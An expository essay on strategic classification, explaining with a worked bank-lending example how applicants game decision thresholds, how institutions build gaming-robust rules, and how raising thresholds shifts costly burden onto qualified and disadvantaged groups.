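# Strategic classification and the long-term burden on disadvantaged groups

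## How people adapt to a decision rule

Strategic classification is the study of rules that accept or reject people who know something about the rule and can change their applications to suit it. It draws on machine learning and economics, and its usual examples are loans, jobs and university places. Economists call part of the problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An institution that expects this can protect itself by setting a higher threshold than it would otherwise need. But people who deserved to pass at the lower threshold must then meet the higher one too, and some groups start further from it or need more money or effort to get closer to it. Researchers disagree about how much of that burden an institution may impose, and what it should do about it as one year's decisions affect the next. They mostly use the same model.

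### A lender and its applicants

A bank would like to lend to everyone who will repay and to nobody who will not, but it cannot observe in advance who will repay. It can observe an applicant's *features*, which here are how promptly she paid past bills, how much she owes, and how long she has held her accounts. The bank cares about her *qualification*, which is whether she would repay. The bank is the *institution* in this example, but an employer, a university or a benefits agency could be one too. The institution sets a rule that turns features into a yes or a no.

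Applicants find out what the rule rewards and act on it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of creditworthy Americans who open a certain number of credit lines within a certain period to raise their credit scores. The new credit lines change the borrower's record, but she is about as likely to repay as before.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, formulated the problem in the way most later work does. Their opening example is a school that might admit children partly by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success in class rather well. Parents would then buy books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule. Contestant sees it and pays to change his features if the change is worth the money, and Jury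 then applies the rule to the features he presents. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had already described spam in much the same way, with the email provider committing to a filter and the spammer rewriting messages to get past it.

Brückner and Scheffer thought it unsafe to assume that the decision maker and the people being classified choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice, because a spammer can probe a filter before writing a message. The two sides' interests also partly align. When a good student gets into a good college, both gain, which is why Hardt and colleagues set aside the older models in which one player's loss is always the other's win.

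### The applicant's problem and the institution's

An applicant with features x chooses the features x' that she will present, so as to make the following quantity as large as possible:

f(x') − c(x, x')

Here f is the institution's rule, and f(x') is 1 if the rule accepts someone with features x' and 0 otherwise. The second term, c(x, x'), is the cost of changing from x to x', in money, time or trouble. It is measured in units where acceptance is worth 1, so a cost of 0.3 equals three tenths of what the loan is worth to her. Her *best response*, often written Δ(x), is the x' that makes f(x') − c(x, x') largest.

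An applicant whom the rule already accepts does nothing, because any change would have a cost and no benefit. An applicant for whom reaching acceptance would cost more than 1 also does nothing, and is rejected. Everyone in between changes just enough to be accepted, since further effort would gain them nothing.

Milli and colleagues use this version, which scores rejection as 0 and acceptance as 1. Hardt and colleagues score them as −1 and +1, so their applicants gain 2 by getting in and move when the cost is below 2, but this is only a difference of units. When cost and benefit are exactly equal, an applicant stays put in Hardt and colleagues' version but moves and gets in under Milli and colleagues'. The example below follows Milli and colleagues' rule for ties.

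Hardt and colleagues worked mainly with a separable cost function c, in which every set of features has its own price and the applicant pays the difference between the old price and the new one. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and going down is free. According to Podimata's survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, the other common choice is to charge by distance, with a fixed cost per unit of change in any direction. The two are equivalent for a person moving up a single scale at a constant price per point.

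The institution wants its decisions to match applicants' real qualifications. An applicant who starts with features x has a real qualification h(x), which is 1 or 0, and presents features Δ(x) in response to the rule. The institution looks for the rule f that makes f(Δ(x)) equal h(x) for as many people as possible. The central difficulty is that the rule operates on the features people present, while their real qualification (in this basic version) depends on the features they started with. For each rule it might announce, the institution works out how applicants would respond, and then it picks the rule that leaves it best off after the response. The outcome is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a term from economics for games in which a leader commits first and a follower reacts.

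### A worked example

Suppose the bank reduces each record to a score from 0 to 100, and applicants are qualified if their score is at least 60 before anyone tries to influence it. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant. Members of group A can raise their score at a cost of 0.05 per point, so they will add at most 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 points. For members of group B the cost is 0.10 per point, so they will add at most 10. The example starts with group A, which is enough to show the mechanism.

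Accepting everyone who scores 60 or above would work perfectly if scores stayed fixed, but applicants can raise them. Anyone in group A who starts at 40 or above can reach 60 at a cost of 1 or less, so the bank ends up lending to all of them, including those who started between 40 and 60, none of whom are qualified. If group A's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the bank would wrongly accept one in five of the group's applicants.

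The bank can anticipate how applicants will respond when it sets its threshold. A threshold of t admits everyone in group A who starts at t − 20 or above. The bank wants that starting point to be 60, so it sets t at 80, which admits exactly the qualified applicants in group A. An applicant who starts at 59 would need 21 points, at a cost of 1.05, and gives up. An applicant who starts at 60 needs 20 points, at a cost of 1.00, and gets in.

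| Original score (group A) | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Would cost 1.25; stays, rejected | Would cost 2.25; stays, rejected |
| 45 | Climbs 15, pays 0.75, accepted | Would cost 1.75; stays, rejected |
| 60 | Accepted at no cost | Climbs 20, pays 1.00, accepted |
| 70 | Accepted at no cost | Climbs 10, pays 0.50, accepted |
| 85 | Accepted at no cost | Accepted at no cost |

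*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for any rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, provided that each unit of change in a feature takes a fixed amount of effort or money. Suppose the best such rule for a world in which nobody responds has its threshold raised by the most that an applicant would find it worthwhile to add to her total. The new rule then makes exactly as many errors after people respond as the old one would have made if nobody had responded. The proof requires these amounts to be the same for everyone. Because they differ between groups A and B, no single increase in the threshold works for both.

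Raising the threshold to 80 has two drawbacks. The bank has to know how much effort or money it takes applicants to gain a point, or learn a workable rule from data without knowing this. And qualified people with scores from 60 to 79, who would have gotten loans under the lower threshold without doing anything, now have to spend effort or money to raise their scores. Critics of such rules measure this effort and expense as *social burden*.

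### Gaming and improvement

*Gaming* means changing one's features without becoming more qualified. In the example, a person who starts at 45 and presents a 60 is gaming, because they are no better a risk than before. With *improvement*, a person's features change because they have become more qualified.

Gaming in this sense does not have to involve lying. The parents in the school example own the books, and Hardt and colleagues use the word only for tactics that break no rules. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) use it more broadly. They count both learning tricks for a standardised admissions test from a tutor and cheating on the test as gaming, because neither makes a student more likely to graduate.

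Early work tended to treat every response as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) objected to this in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* A student facing an exam can learn the material, learn the quirks of the exam's format, or cheat. All three raise the mark, which is all the teacher sees. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Daniel Koretz, who writes on educational testing and distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation, including cheating. In his view, only three (working more effectively, teaching more, and working harder) are what supporters of high-stakes tests hope for. Kleinberg and Raghavan also argue that a rule no effort can influence would remove the reason to study as well as the cheating.

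Whether people improve or merely game a decision rule depends on whether the behaviour it rewards causes the quality it is meant to predict. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) makes this distinction precise. Its example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, which leads applicants to contribute more. The extra contributions make applicants better at the job if engineers learn by contributing, but only make them look skilled if skilled engineers simply tend to contribute. The company's data on past applicants could look alike in both cases. The paper compares the population's average qualification before and after people respond to a rule. The rule encourages improvement if the average rises, and gaming otherwise. Because the average can rise even when many individuals game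 the rule, the paper also defines the same measure for each person.

Whether people improve in response to a decision rule depends on how difficult each change is, as well as on which features cause quality. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the rule uses only a symptom of quality and people improve anyway, because changing the symptom together with its underlying cause is easier than changing the symptom alone.

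The distinction can change which threshold is better. If every point gained in group A is genuine, a threshold of 60 leads everyone between 40 and 59 to raise their score to 60, and they are creditworthy when they reach it. The bank makes no mistakes. It also makes none at 80, because people below 60 find the climb too demanding, remain unqualified, and are correctly turned down. The two thresholds are equally accurate, but only the lower one leads the people who started between 40 and 59 to become able to repay.

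Shrivastava and colleagues study cases between pure gaming and pure improvement. In their model, the probability that someone is qualified rises with their score, and a person who moves to a new score takes on the chance of repayment that people at that score originally had. For a single score, they show that the best threshold is at least as high as the best one for people who do not respond, and at most as high as the best one for people who only game. This result depends mostly on the assumption about repayment. They defend that assumption for features that are skills or real credentials rather than signals, but it plainly fails in the example of the unread books.

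### What can change between rounds

Banks lend repeatedly. In the repeated version of the game that Podimata sets out, a new applicant arrives in each round, the institution announces either the old rule or a revised one, and the applicant responds. The institution knows throughout how much applicants value acceptance and how much money or effort it takes them to change. Three separate things may change between rounds, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

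The most visible change is in applicants' features. After a year with the threshold at 60, the records of group A contain nobody between 40 and 59 and many people at exactly 60, most of whom will not repay if those who raised their scores did so by gaming. A bank that fits next year's rule to these records will conclude that 60 is a bad score, which is accurate for the recorded applicants as a group but misjudges those who had a 60 all along.

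If applicants raise their scores partly by becoming better qualified, the bank has a better pool of borrowers and could lend to more of them at the same risk. But it cannot tell from the scores alone whether applicants are better qualified or only have higher scores.

The cost of adapting can also change while everyone's ability and starting score stay the same. Suppose the cost of gaining a point falls from 0.05 to 0.04 for group A. Its members can now raise their scores by 25 points, so the threshold of 80 that was right last year admits all of them who start at 55 or above. Sometimes the institution causes the change. Alhanouti and colleagues point to the American colleges that stopped requiring test scores during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell in the following years, while families shifted their spending towards essay coaching and extracurricular activities.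 In their model, the institution stays the same but the applicants are new each year, so each year's applicants face costs that the previous year's rule helped to set.

Adapting to a rule can also become much easier for reasons outside any institution's control. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts, before and after language models made it possible to write a tailored application with very little effort. Before, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of getting it as much as cutting the asking price by $26, where most bids were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it took effort and effort predicted who would finish the job. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer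 predicted successful work. In the running example, if gaining points took no effort or money, everyone could reach any threshold and no threshold would be useful. The difficulty of adapting is therefore part of what makes a rule informative, even though it burdens the people who have to adapt.

### Which institutions the model fits

*Strategic ML* (Rosenfeld, 2024), a tutorial for machine-learning researchers, lists thirteen assumptions behind the standard set-up. These include that everybody wants acceptance, the rule is public, costs are fixed and the same for all, people calculate correctly and respond independently of one another, there is only one round, and the institution cares only about accuracy. No real institution satisfies all thirteen. The model comes closest where an institution applies an explicit rule to large numbers of people, can accept everyone who satisfies it, and lets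 applicants work out what the rule rewards.

Consumer lending fits the model fairly well. FICO, which says nearly all American lenders use its credit scores, publishes the weight of each category in a score: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and credit mix. These weights show borrowers which categories matter most, but not how many points a particular step will add. The model fits about as well for universities with published admissions formulas, benefits agencies that award points for eligibility, and large employers that filter applications by software. It can still partly apply when an institution keeps its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues observe that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, and Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

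The model fits less well for a college with a fixed number of places, because each applicant's chances depend on how much the others raise their scores. It fits even less well for a panel that judges each case individually and has no rule to announce. Even for lenders, assuming that applicants calculate perfectly makes the predicted changes in behaviour too abrupt. With the threshold at 60, a member of group A who starts at 40 raises her score by the full 20 points, while one who starts at 39 does nothing. This leaves a gap in the scores from 40 up to 60 and a spike at 60. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt show that such jumps follow from assuming rational applicants with perfect information, and note that data on real populations often do not contain them.

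## The case for rules that anticipate gaming

The argument for a robust rule, one that stays accurate after applicants respond, starts with the harm done by a rule that ignores gaming. Such a rule hurts honest applicants as well as the bank, and it favours whoever can game it most easily. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the bank keeps its threshold at 60. Members of group A can add 20 points and members of group B can add 10. Out of every 200 applicants, 80 are qualified, but 110 reach the threshold. If the bank has money for 80 loans and draws names at random from the 110, about 22 loans go to people who will not repay, and about 22 people who would have repaid go without. Two thirds of the bad loans go to group A, because its members can add twice as many points.

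Hardt and colleagues also argue that if a published rule could stay accurate, fear of gaming would no longer be a good reason to keep it secret. That fear is a common reason for secrecy, notably in credit scoring, although the public may want to see the rules and regulators sometimes require disclosure. Hardt and colleagues concede that their analysis may show, in some cases, that only secrecy works.

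Rules that don't anticipate gaming can be quite vulnerable to it. In *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) trained linear rules on nine public datasets without regard to gaming, then computed the share of people who would find it worthwhile to change their own result. The share ranged from 0.3% to 38%, and was about 25% on a dataset of borrowers. These figures depend on the assumed cost of changing a feature.

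### Building a robust linear rule

A linear rule adds a constant b to the weighted sum of an applicant's features, w·x, and accepts the applicant if the total is at least zero. To make such a rule robust, the institution needs to know the largest increase in the total that an applicant would be willing to change their features to achieve. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, derive this maximum for any cost that grows with the length of the change from the original features x to the altered features x', for many ways of measuring length.

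The first step is to express the benefit of acceptance as a distance. Let r, the applicant's reach, be the largest change worth making to gain acceptance. For group A, r is 20 points.

An applicant with reach r then looks for the direction that raises her total most. She maximises w·δ over all changes δ of length r or less. Doubling the length of a change doubles what it adds, so the answer is r times the most that a change of length 1 can add. Mathematicians call this last quantity the *dual norm* of the weights, written D(w) here. The result is:

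largest rise = r × D(w)

The dual norm, D(w), is the most that one unit of effort can raise the score. It depends on the weights and on how effort adds up across features. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 4, and the applicant has a reach of 2. If effort on one feature adds to effort on the other, she puts all of it into the feature with weight 4, so D(w) is 4 and the largest rise is 8. If effort is measured as straight-line distance, she does best by changing both features, so D(w) is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the largest rise is 10. If the second feature also takes twice the effort per unit, its weight counts for half, and the largest rise falls to about 7.2.

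Finally, the institution subtracts r × D(w) from b, which raises the threshold by the same amount. After people respond, the new rule makes the same decision in every case that the old rule would have made if nobody had responded, as happened when the bank moved its threshold from 60 to 80 for group A. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conclude that gaming does not make the statistical problem harder when an institution knows how people will respond.

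The institution still has to find good weights. The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly because it jumps as the weights change, so programmers usually minimise a substitute such as the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b)}, where y is +1 for a qualified applicant and −1 for an unqualified one. The loss is zero when an applicant is on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1, and it increases linearly as the total, w·x + b, moves from there towards the wrong side.

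Applying this loss to the features that people present after responding does not work. As Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, explain, everyone who moves stops exactly on the boundary, with a total of zero and a loss of one. If the boundary shifts, they stop on the new one, so the loss gives no hint about which way to adjust the weights. The *strategic hinge loss* avoids this by crediting everyone with the largest rise in advance:

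max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b + r × D(w))}

Suppose applicants can raise their totals by at most 10. An unqualified applicant with a total of −6 has an ordinary hinge loss of 0, because the rule rejects her by a wide margin. Her strategic loss is 5, because she could raise her total past the boundary. For a qualified applicant with the same total, the ordinary loss is 7 and the strategic loss is 0.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld adapted this loss from a version that covered only straight-line distance. They prove that its average is never below the rule's true error rate after people respond, so reducing the loss lowers an upper limit on that error rate. But the extra term can give the loss several low points, and training may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Adding a penalty of λ × r × D(w), with λ at least as large as the share of applicants who are qualified, makes the problem convex, so any low point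 is the lowest.

### When an institution can learn a good rule

Hardt and colleagues proved that when costs are separable, meaning that every set of features has its own cost, an institution can come close to the best accuracy that any rule could reach under gaming. The institution must know the costs, but it needs only a sample of applicants and their true qualifications.

The proof reduces the problem to choosing one threshold. Suppose the lowest price among the records a rule accepts is p. Acceptance is worth 2 in the model's units, so an applicant gets in whenever her own record is worth more than p − 2. A rule that accepts every record priced at p or above lets in exactly the same people. The institution can therefore consider only thresholds on price without losing anything, and with m examples it has at most m + 1 thresholds to try. The data and computing time it needs grow at a manageable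 (polynomial) rate as it demands more accuracy. This holds even for qualifications so intricate that no efficient method could learn them if there were no gaming.

The theorem guarantees only a result close to the best possible under gaming. With separable costs, every rule sorts people by the cost assigned to their original record, and any information not reflected in that cost is lost. If a school's applicants can change, at no cost, everything except the number of books, the school can sort them only by books. Under the costs that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study, every change has a cost, and a linear rule loses nothing.

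Hardt and colleagues extended their method to applicants who have k separable ways of changing and choose the one with the lowest cost, but its running time grows exponentially with k. For general costs, finding a rule very close to the best is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless P = NP. This holds even if the costs behave like ordinary distances and the institution knows everyone's true qualification. The margin that counts as "very close" shrinks as the population grows, so the theorem does not rule out efficient methods with a fixed, coarser margin.

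Gaming can also increase the amount of data an institution needs to learn a rule, sometimes without limit. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of rules on a single scale that is about as easy to learn as a family can be. In a simplified version, each rule accepts a few isolated points near whole numbers, and the decimals of each point encode the full list of those whole numbers. One accepted applicant is therefore enough to identify the entire rule. Once people can move a third of a unit, however, anyone within reach of an accepted point gets in, the decimals no longer matter, and every combination of acceptances and rejections at the whole numbers becomes possible. In the full construction, no amount of data is enough. Such rules are contrived, and the paper also proves that learning is possible again when both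 the rules and the possible moves can be described using arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and comparisons. That covers linear rules, decision trees and common neural networks.

### When the institution misjudges the costs

All of this assumes that the institution knows what it costs people to change. Hardt and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters using 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. They assigned rough costs to 15 features. For example, removing a web address loses a spammer revenue, while adding words takes almost no effort. They then gave their algorithm different costs from the ones the simulated spammers faced, and varied the amount of gaming. Their classifier beat a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming, even when there was only a little gaming. Blending the two classifiers often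 did better still.

A theorem by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld seems to contradict this. Suppose every unqualified applicant scores 59, every qualified one scores 61, and everyone can add 20 points. Any threshold above 79 and no higher than 81 is perfect. A bank that believes people can add 25 points will choose a threshold above 84, which nobody can reach. A bank that believes they can add only 15 will choose 76 or less, and everybody gets in. They prove that for any two different cost functions of the kind they study, however similar, there is a population for which each has a perfect rule, but the perfect rule for one misjudges either all the qualified or all the unqualified people under the other.

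The population in that proof is an extreme case, with a gap between the two groups narrower than the bank's mistake. They therefore also examine two bell-shaped groups of equal size. Let m be the distance from each group's centre to the midpoint between them, σ the spread of each group, and e the institution's error about how far people will move towards acceptance. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve below z, the wrong cost adds this much to the error rate:

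Φ(m/σ) − ½[Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ)]

If m is 2σ, a rule with the right costs makes mistakes about 2.3% of the time. An e of half a σ adds 1.4 percentage points, which most institutions could tolerate, while an e of 2σ adds about 23. Errors that large arise most easily when a feature has a low cost of change, because reach is the inverse of cost. If a bank believes that a point costs 0.02 when it costs 0.01, it expects people to add 50 points, but they add 100. The same error of 0.01 on a feature that costs 0.50 hardly matters. Errors on separate features also accumulate, and in their calculations the added error rate approaches 50 percentage points as the number of features grows.

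The two findings are compatible because they compare a rule that assumes the wrong costs of gaming with different alternatives. The spam experiment compares it with a rule that ignores gaming, and the theorems compare it with a rule that assumes the right costs. An institution that misjudges the costs can therefore do much worse than one that knows them and still do better than one that ignores gaming.

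An institution also cannot protect itself by assuming that change is very easy and setting a high threshold. Some qualified people start below the threshold and would raise their scores enough to be accepted, but an excessive threshold puts acceptance out of their reach. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead have the institution state an *uncertainty set*, the costs it considers plausible, with a lower and upper limit for each feature. The institution then chooses the weights that minimize its loss under the worst cost in the set.

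The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it finds the cost in the set that produces the largest loss for the current weights. Costs affect the loss only through the single number D(w). As D(w) varies, the loss traces a chain of straight segments, so its highest point must be at a joint or an end, and sorting the examples is enough to find it. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that worst cost. After T rounds with n examples, the rule's error under any cost in the set is at most the lowest worst-case hinge loss that any rule could achieve, plus terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√T and 1/√n. Halving those terms takes four times as many rounds and four times as much data. The guarantee is weak if that lowest loss is high, as it may be when the set is wide, and it doesn't hold if the true cost lies outside the set.

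### Non-linear rules and vague ones

Many institutions now use neural networks, for which no formula gives the applicant's best response. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that responses can also change the shape of such a rule. In the experiments, as people became able to change their features further, the line between those who ended up accepted and rejected usually became more intricate than the published boundary. When the published boundary was already very intricate and people could change their features a lot, that line could become simpler, because parts of the boundary stopped affecting anyone.

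Geary and colleagues compute a person's response by searching for the lowest-cost change that wins acceptance, provided the cost is below the benefit. They handle these two conditions with Lagrange multipliers, penalties that rise while a condition remains unmet. Their training method then accounts for both the direct effect of adjusting the network on its decisions and the indirect effect of people responding differently. On nine datasets with simulated responses, it was the most accurate of four methods on six, tied for first on one, and was less accurate than another method on two.

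Compared with a network trained as if nobody would respond, the new method gained 4.75 percentage points at best, on data about bank customers, and lost 0.6 at worst. An older method that also anticipates gaming, but approximates people's responses more crudely, scored below the network that ignored gaming on six of the nine datasets, including by 13 points on the bank data. Anticipating gaming with a bad model of behaviour can therefore be worse than ignoring it. Geary and colleagues also acknowledge that their robust networks reject some people who would otherwise have had no reason to game, and who must now game to get in.

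Hikri and Rosenfeld change what applicants know by having the institution publish a set of possible rules that includes the real one. Applicants in the model change their features only if the change would get them accepted under every rule in the set. Their example is an employer who announces that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or the fundamentals of algorithms, without saying which. A candidate who is strong in both doesn't have to do anything, while a candidate who is strong in only one has to prepare for both to be sure of passing, and may decide that it is too much work.

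In one artificial population, where no straight line separates the qualified from the unqualified, a linear rule that ignored gaming was 62.9% accurate and a standard robust rule was 88.4% accurate. Publishing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and publishing three raised it to 99.2%. Several lines together can mark out a corner that one line cannot, so vagueness lets a linear rule behave like a more flexible one. Being vague only about the threshold cannot raise the best attainable accuracy. Complete vagueness stops everyone from responding and leaves the institution with an ordinary linear rule, so a moderate amount works best. The burden on qualified people also varies with the amount of vagueness. An unrestricted institution could publish a rule alongside its exact opposite, so the model includes a regulator who limits the set of rules it can publish.

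These gains depend on applicants who insist on certainty. Applicants willing to study one topic and take a chance would undo some of them. These tests used computed responses, as did the spam and neural-network experiments, whereas a field experiment in Kenya tested a robust rule on real people.

### Applicants with different reach

Because groups A and B differ in reach, no single threshold suits both, but the bank still has to choose one.

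| Threshold | Group A: unqualified people accepted | Group B: unqualified people accepted | Group B: qualified people rejected | Mistakes among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% of the group | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| 70 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 75 | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% |

Anticipating gaming still cuts the bank's mistakes by two thirds. But every threshold from 70 to 80 is equally accurate overall, and the choice among them determines who bears the remaining mistakes. At 70, the mistakes are all bad loans to group A, while at 80 they are all refusals to qualified people in group B, whose only disadvantage is that it is harder for them to raise their scores. A bank that considers a default worse than a lost customer will choose 80. The robustness argument is that rules should stop easy gaming from deciding who gets a loan, and it gives no reason to object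 to this choice.

Differences in cost also weaken the mathematical guarantees. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) notes that Hardt and colleagues' reduction to a single threshold holds for one group, or for several with the same costs, but needs a further assumption to produce an efficient method when groups' costs differ. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) shows that when costs vary from person to person, the standard measure of how much data linear rules need is infinite in one case, and finding the rule that best fits a given sample is NP-hard in another.

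### The price of planning for the worst

Planning for the worst case can raise the average error, especially when the worst case is rare. Suppose the bank deals only with group A, whose members can add 20 points in nine years out of ten and 25 in the tenth, and must set its threshold without knowing which kind of year it is. A threshold of 80 makes no mistakes in ordinary years and wrongly accepts 5% of applicants in the unusual one, an average error of 0.5%. The threshold with the smallest worst-case error is 82.5, which misjudges 2.5% of applicants every year. This halves the worst-case error but makes the average error five times as large. In the nine ordinary years, everyone the bank misjudges is a qualified applicant it rejects.

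Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm one bad year would do. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld have in mind decisions that an institution cannot repeat or safely experiment with, such as financial regulation or an epidemic vaccination campaign. A lender that sets a new threshold every year can observe how people respond and correct its estimate of their costs, but the methods for doing so limit only the total error over many rounds, not the error in any single round. The worst-case guarantee also holds if costs change from year to year, provided they stay within the set. But it takes that set as given, whereas Alhanouti and colleagues let the plausible costs depend on the institution's previous rule.

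## The case that such rules burden qualified people

When the bank raises its threshold from 60 to 80 to stop gaming, half of group A's qualified members have to raise their scores to get a loan. Milli and colleagues object that earlier work on strategic classification considered only the institution's accuracy, not this burden. They prove that, under certain conditions, an institution cannot gain accuracy by guarding against gaming without making it harder for qualified people to be accepted. They also prove that the added burden is greatest for groups that are already disadvantaged.

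### Measuring the burden

An applicant's *individual burden* under a rule f is the least she would have to pay to gain acceptance:

b(x) = the smallest c(x, x') among all features x' that f accepts

Someone whom the rule already accepts has a burden of zero. The *social burden* is the average over qualified people, with y = 1 marking an applicant who is qualified:

B(f) = E[b(x) | y = 1]

Milli and colleagues deliberately exclude unqualified people from their measure of burden. Defaulting on a loan can do a borrower lasting harm, so it is unclear whether making the loan easier to get would help her.

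In the running example, the scores of qualified people range evenly from 60 to 100. If the threshold is t, a fraction (t − 60)/40 of them fall short, by an average of (t − 60)/2 points. Making up each missing point costs 0.05 in group A and 0.10 in group B.

| Threshold | Qualified people who fall short | Their average shortfall | Group A's burden | Group B's burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | none | 0 | 0 |
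| 70 | 25% | 5 points | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 75 | 37.5% | 7.5 points | 0.141 | 0.281 |
| 80 | 50% | 10 points | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A burden of 0.25 means that the average qualified person would have to spend a quarter of what the loan is worth to her. Raising the threshold by 20 points instead of 10 makes the burden four times as large, because twice as many people fall short and they fall short by twice as much on average. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, also split the burden into how many people fall short and by how much. They study recourse, the steps by which a rejected applicant can reverse a decision, and criticise the usual practice of comparing only the average effort per rejected person. If a lender turns down 1,000 members of one group and 100 of another, and the average effort is the same, that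 comparison shows no unfairness, although ten times as many people in the first group have to make the effort.

The thresholds of 70, 75 and 80 were equally accurate for the two groups together. A bank that looked only at its overall error rate would therefore have no reason to prefer 70 to 80, even though choosing 80 would quadruple the burden on qualified people in both groups.

### Why added accuracy raises the burden

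The theorem depends on how costs relate to qualification. Let ℓ(x) be the *outcome likelihood*, the share of people with features x who are qualified. Milli and colleagues call a cost *outcome-monotonic* if it meets three conditions:

- Moving to features with a higher likelihood costs something, and any other move is free.
- Reaching a given likelihood costs more for people who start lower.
- From a given start, reaching a higher likelihood costs more.

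The argument assumes that repaying loans is harder than going bankrupt, and that every set of features belongs to at least some qualified people. The running example treats everyone scoring above 60 as certain to repay, so it meets these conditions only if the score is used in place of the likelihood of repayment. The argument then works the same way for thresholds of 60 and above.

The proof first reduces every rule to a threshold, as Hardt and colleagues did for separable costs. The threshold τ is the lowest likelihood among the features that the rule accepts. Accepting everyone at or above τ admits the same people, at the same cost to each.

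If nobody responded to the rule, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5, which accepts everyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. When people do respond, a lower threshold still accepts everyone who could get in at 0.5, and anyone else it accepts is less than 50% likely to be qualified. Lowering the threshold below 0.5 therefore cannot improve accuracy, so an institution that wants to be more accurate has to raise it.

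A higher threshold never makes acceptance less costly for anyone, so the social burden cannot fall. If accuracy has changed, the burden must rise, because different people are accepted at the two thresholds, and so someone is accepted at 0.5 but not at the higher threshold. Her old cost of acceptance was at most 1, since she was willing to incur it, and her new cost is more than 1, since she is not. Some of the people with her features are qualified, and their cost has risen with hers, so the average over all qualified people has risen too.

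The same reasoning shows that raising the threshold increases accuracy up to some threshold τ* and reduces it after that, but never reduces the burden. τ* is the Stackelberg equilibrium, the threshold an institution would choose if it cared only about accuracy.

### Choosing a threshold between the extremes

Milli and colleagues conclude that a sensible institution will usually choose a threshold between 0.5 and τ*. For group A, that range is 60 to 80. Above 80, the bank would turn away qualified people and demand more from the rest, so neither side would gain.

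Within the range, each point added to group A's threshold removes the same number of mistakes, 1% of the group, but adds more to the burden than the point before it. Raising the threshold from 60 to 61 adds about 0.0006 to the burden, while raising it from 79 to 80 adds about 0.024, roughly forty times as much. A bank that gave the burden even a modest weight would accept the first few increases and might well reject the last few.

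Milli and colleagues say the choice of threshold depends on the circumstances. A university might drop a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the scores hardly improve its decisions. An aid agency working after a disaster serves people who can least afford to change their records, but its funds are limited, and a low threshold would waste some of them on people who game the rule. A threshold between the two extremes suits it better than either one. Applicants may also take time to learn how to game a rule. Self-published romance authors, for example, traded advice in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. In such cases, an institution could start near the lower extreme and raise its threshold gradually.

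There is also a game-theoretic reason to stop short of τ*. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side could do better by changing its choice while the other side's choice stayed the same. The bank's threshold must therefore be its best choice given the scores that people now present. If the threshold for group A is 65, the people who present exactly 65 started anywhere between 45 and 65, and only a quarter of them are qualified. The bank would do better to reject them all by raising its threshold slightly, so 65 cannot be an equilibrium. If the threshold is 70, half of those who present exactly 70 are qualified, and the bank gains nothing by moving it. The bank also gains nothing by moving any higher threshold up to 80.

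Group A's Nash equilibria are therefore the thresholds from 70 to 80, and the lowest imposes a quarter of the burden of the Stackelberg threshold. Milli and colleagues prove that the Nash thresholds always form a range with τ* at its top. They cite the lower burden as another reason to favor Nash equilibria, adding to an older argument that Stackelberg rules are too cautious because real people do not respond perfectly. However, at a threshold of 70, the unqualified people who get loans make up 10% of group A.

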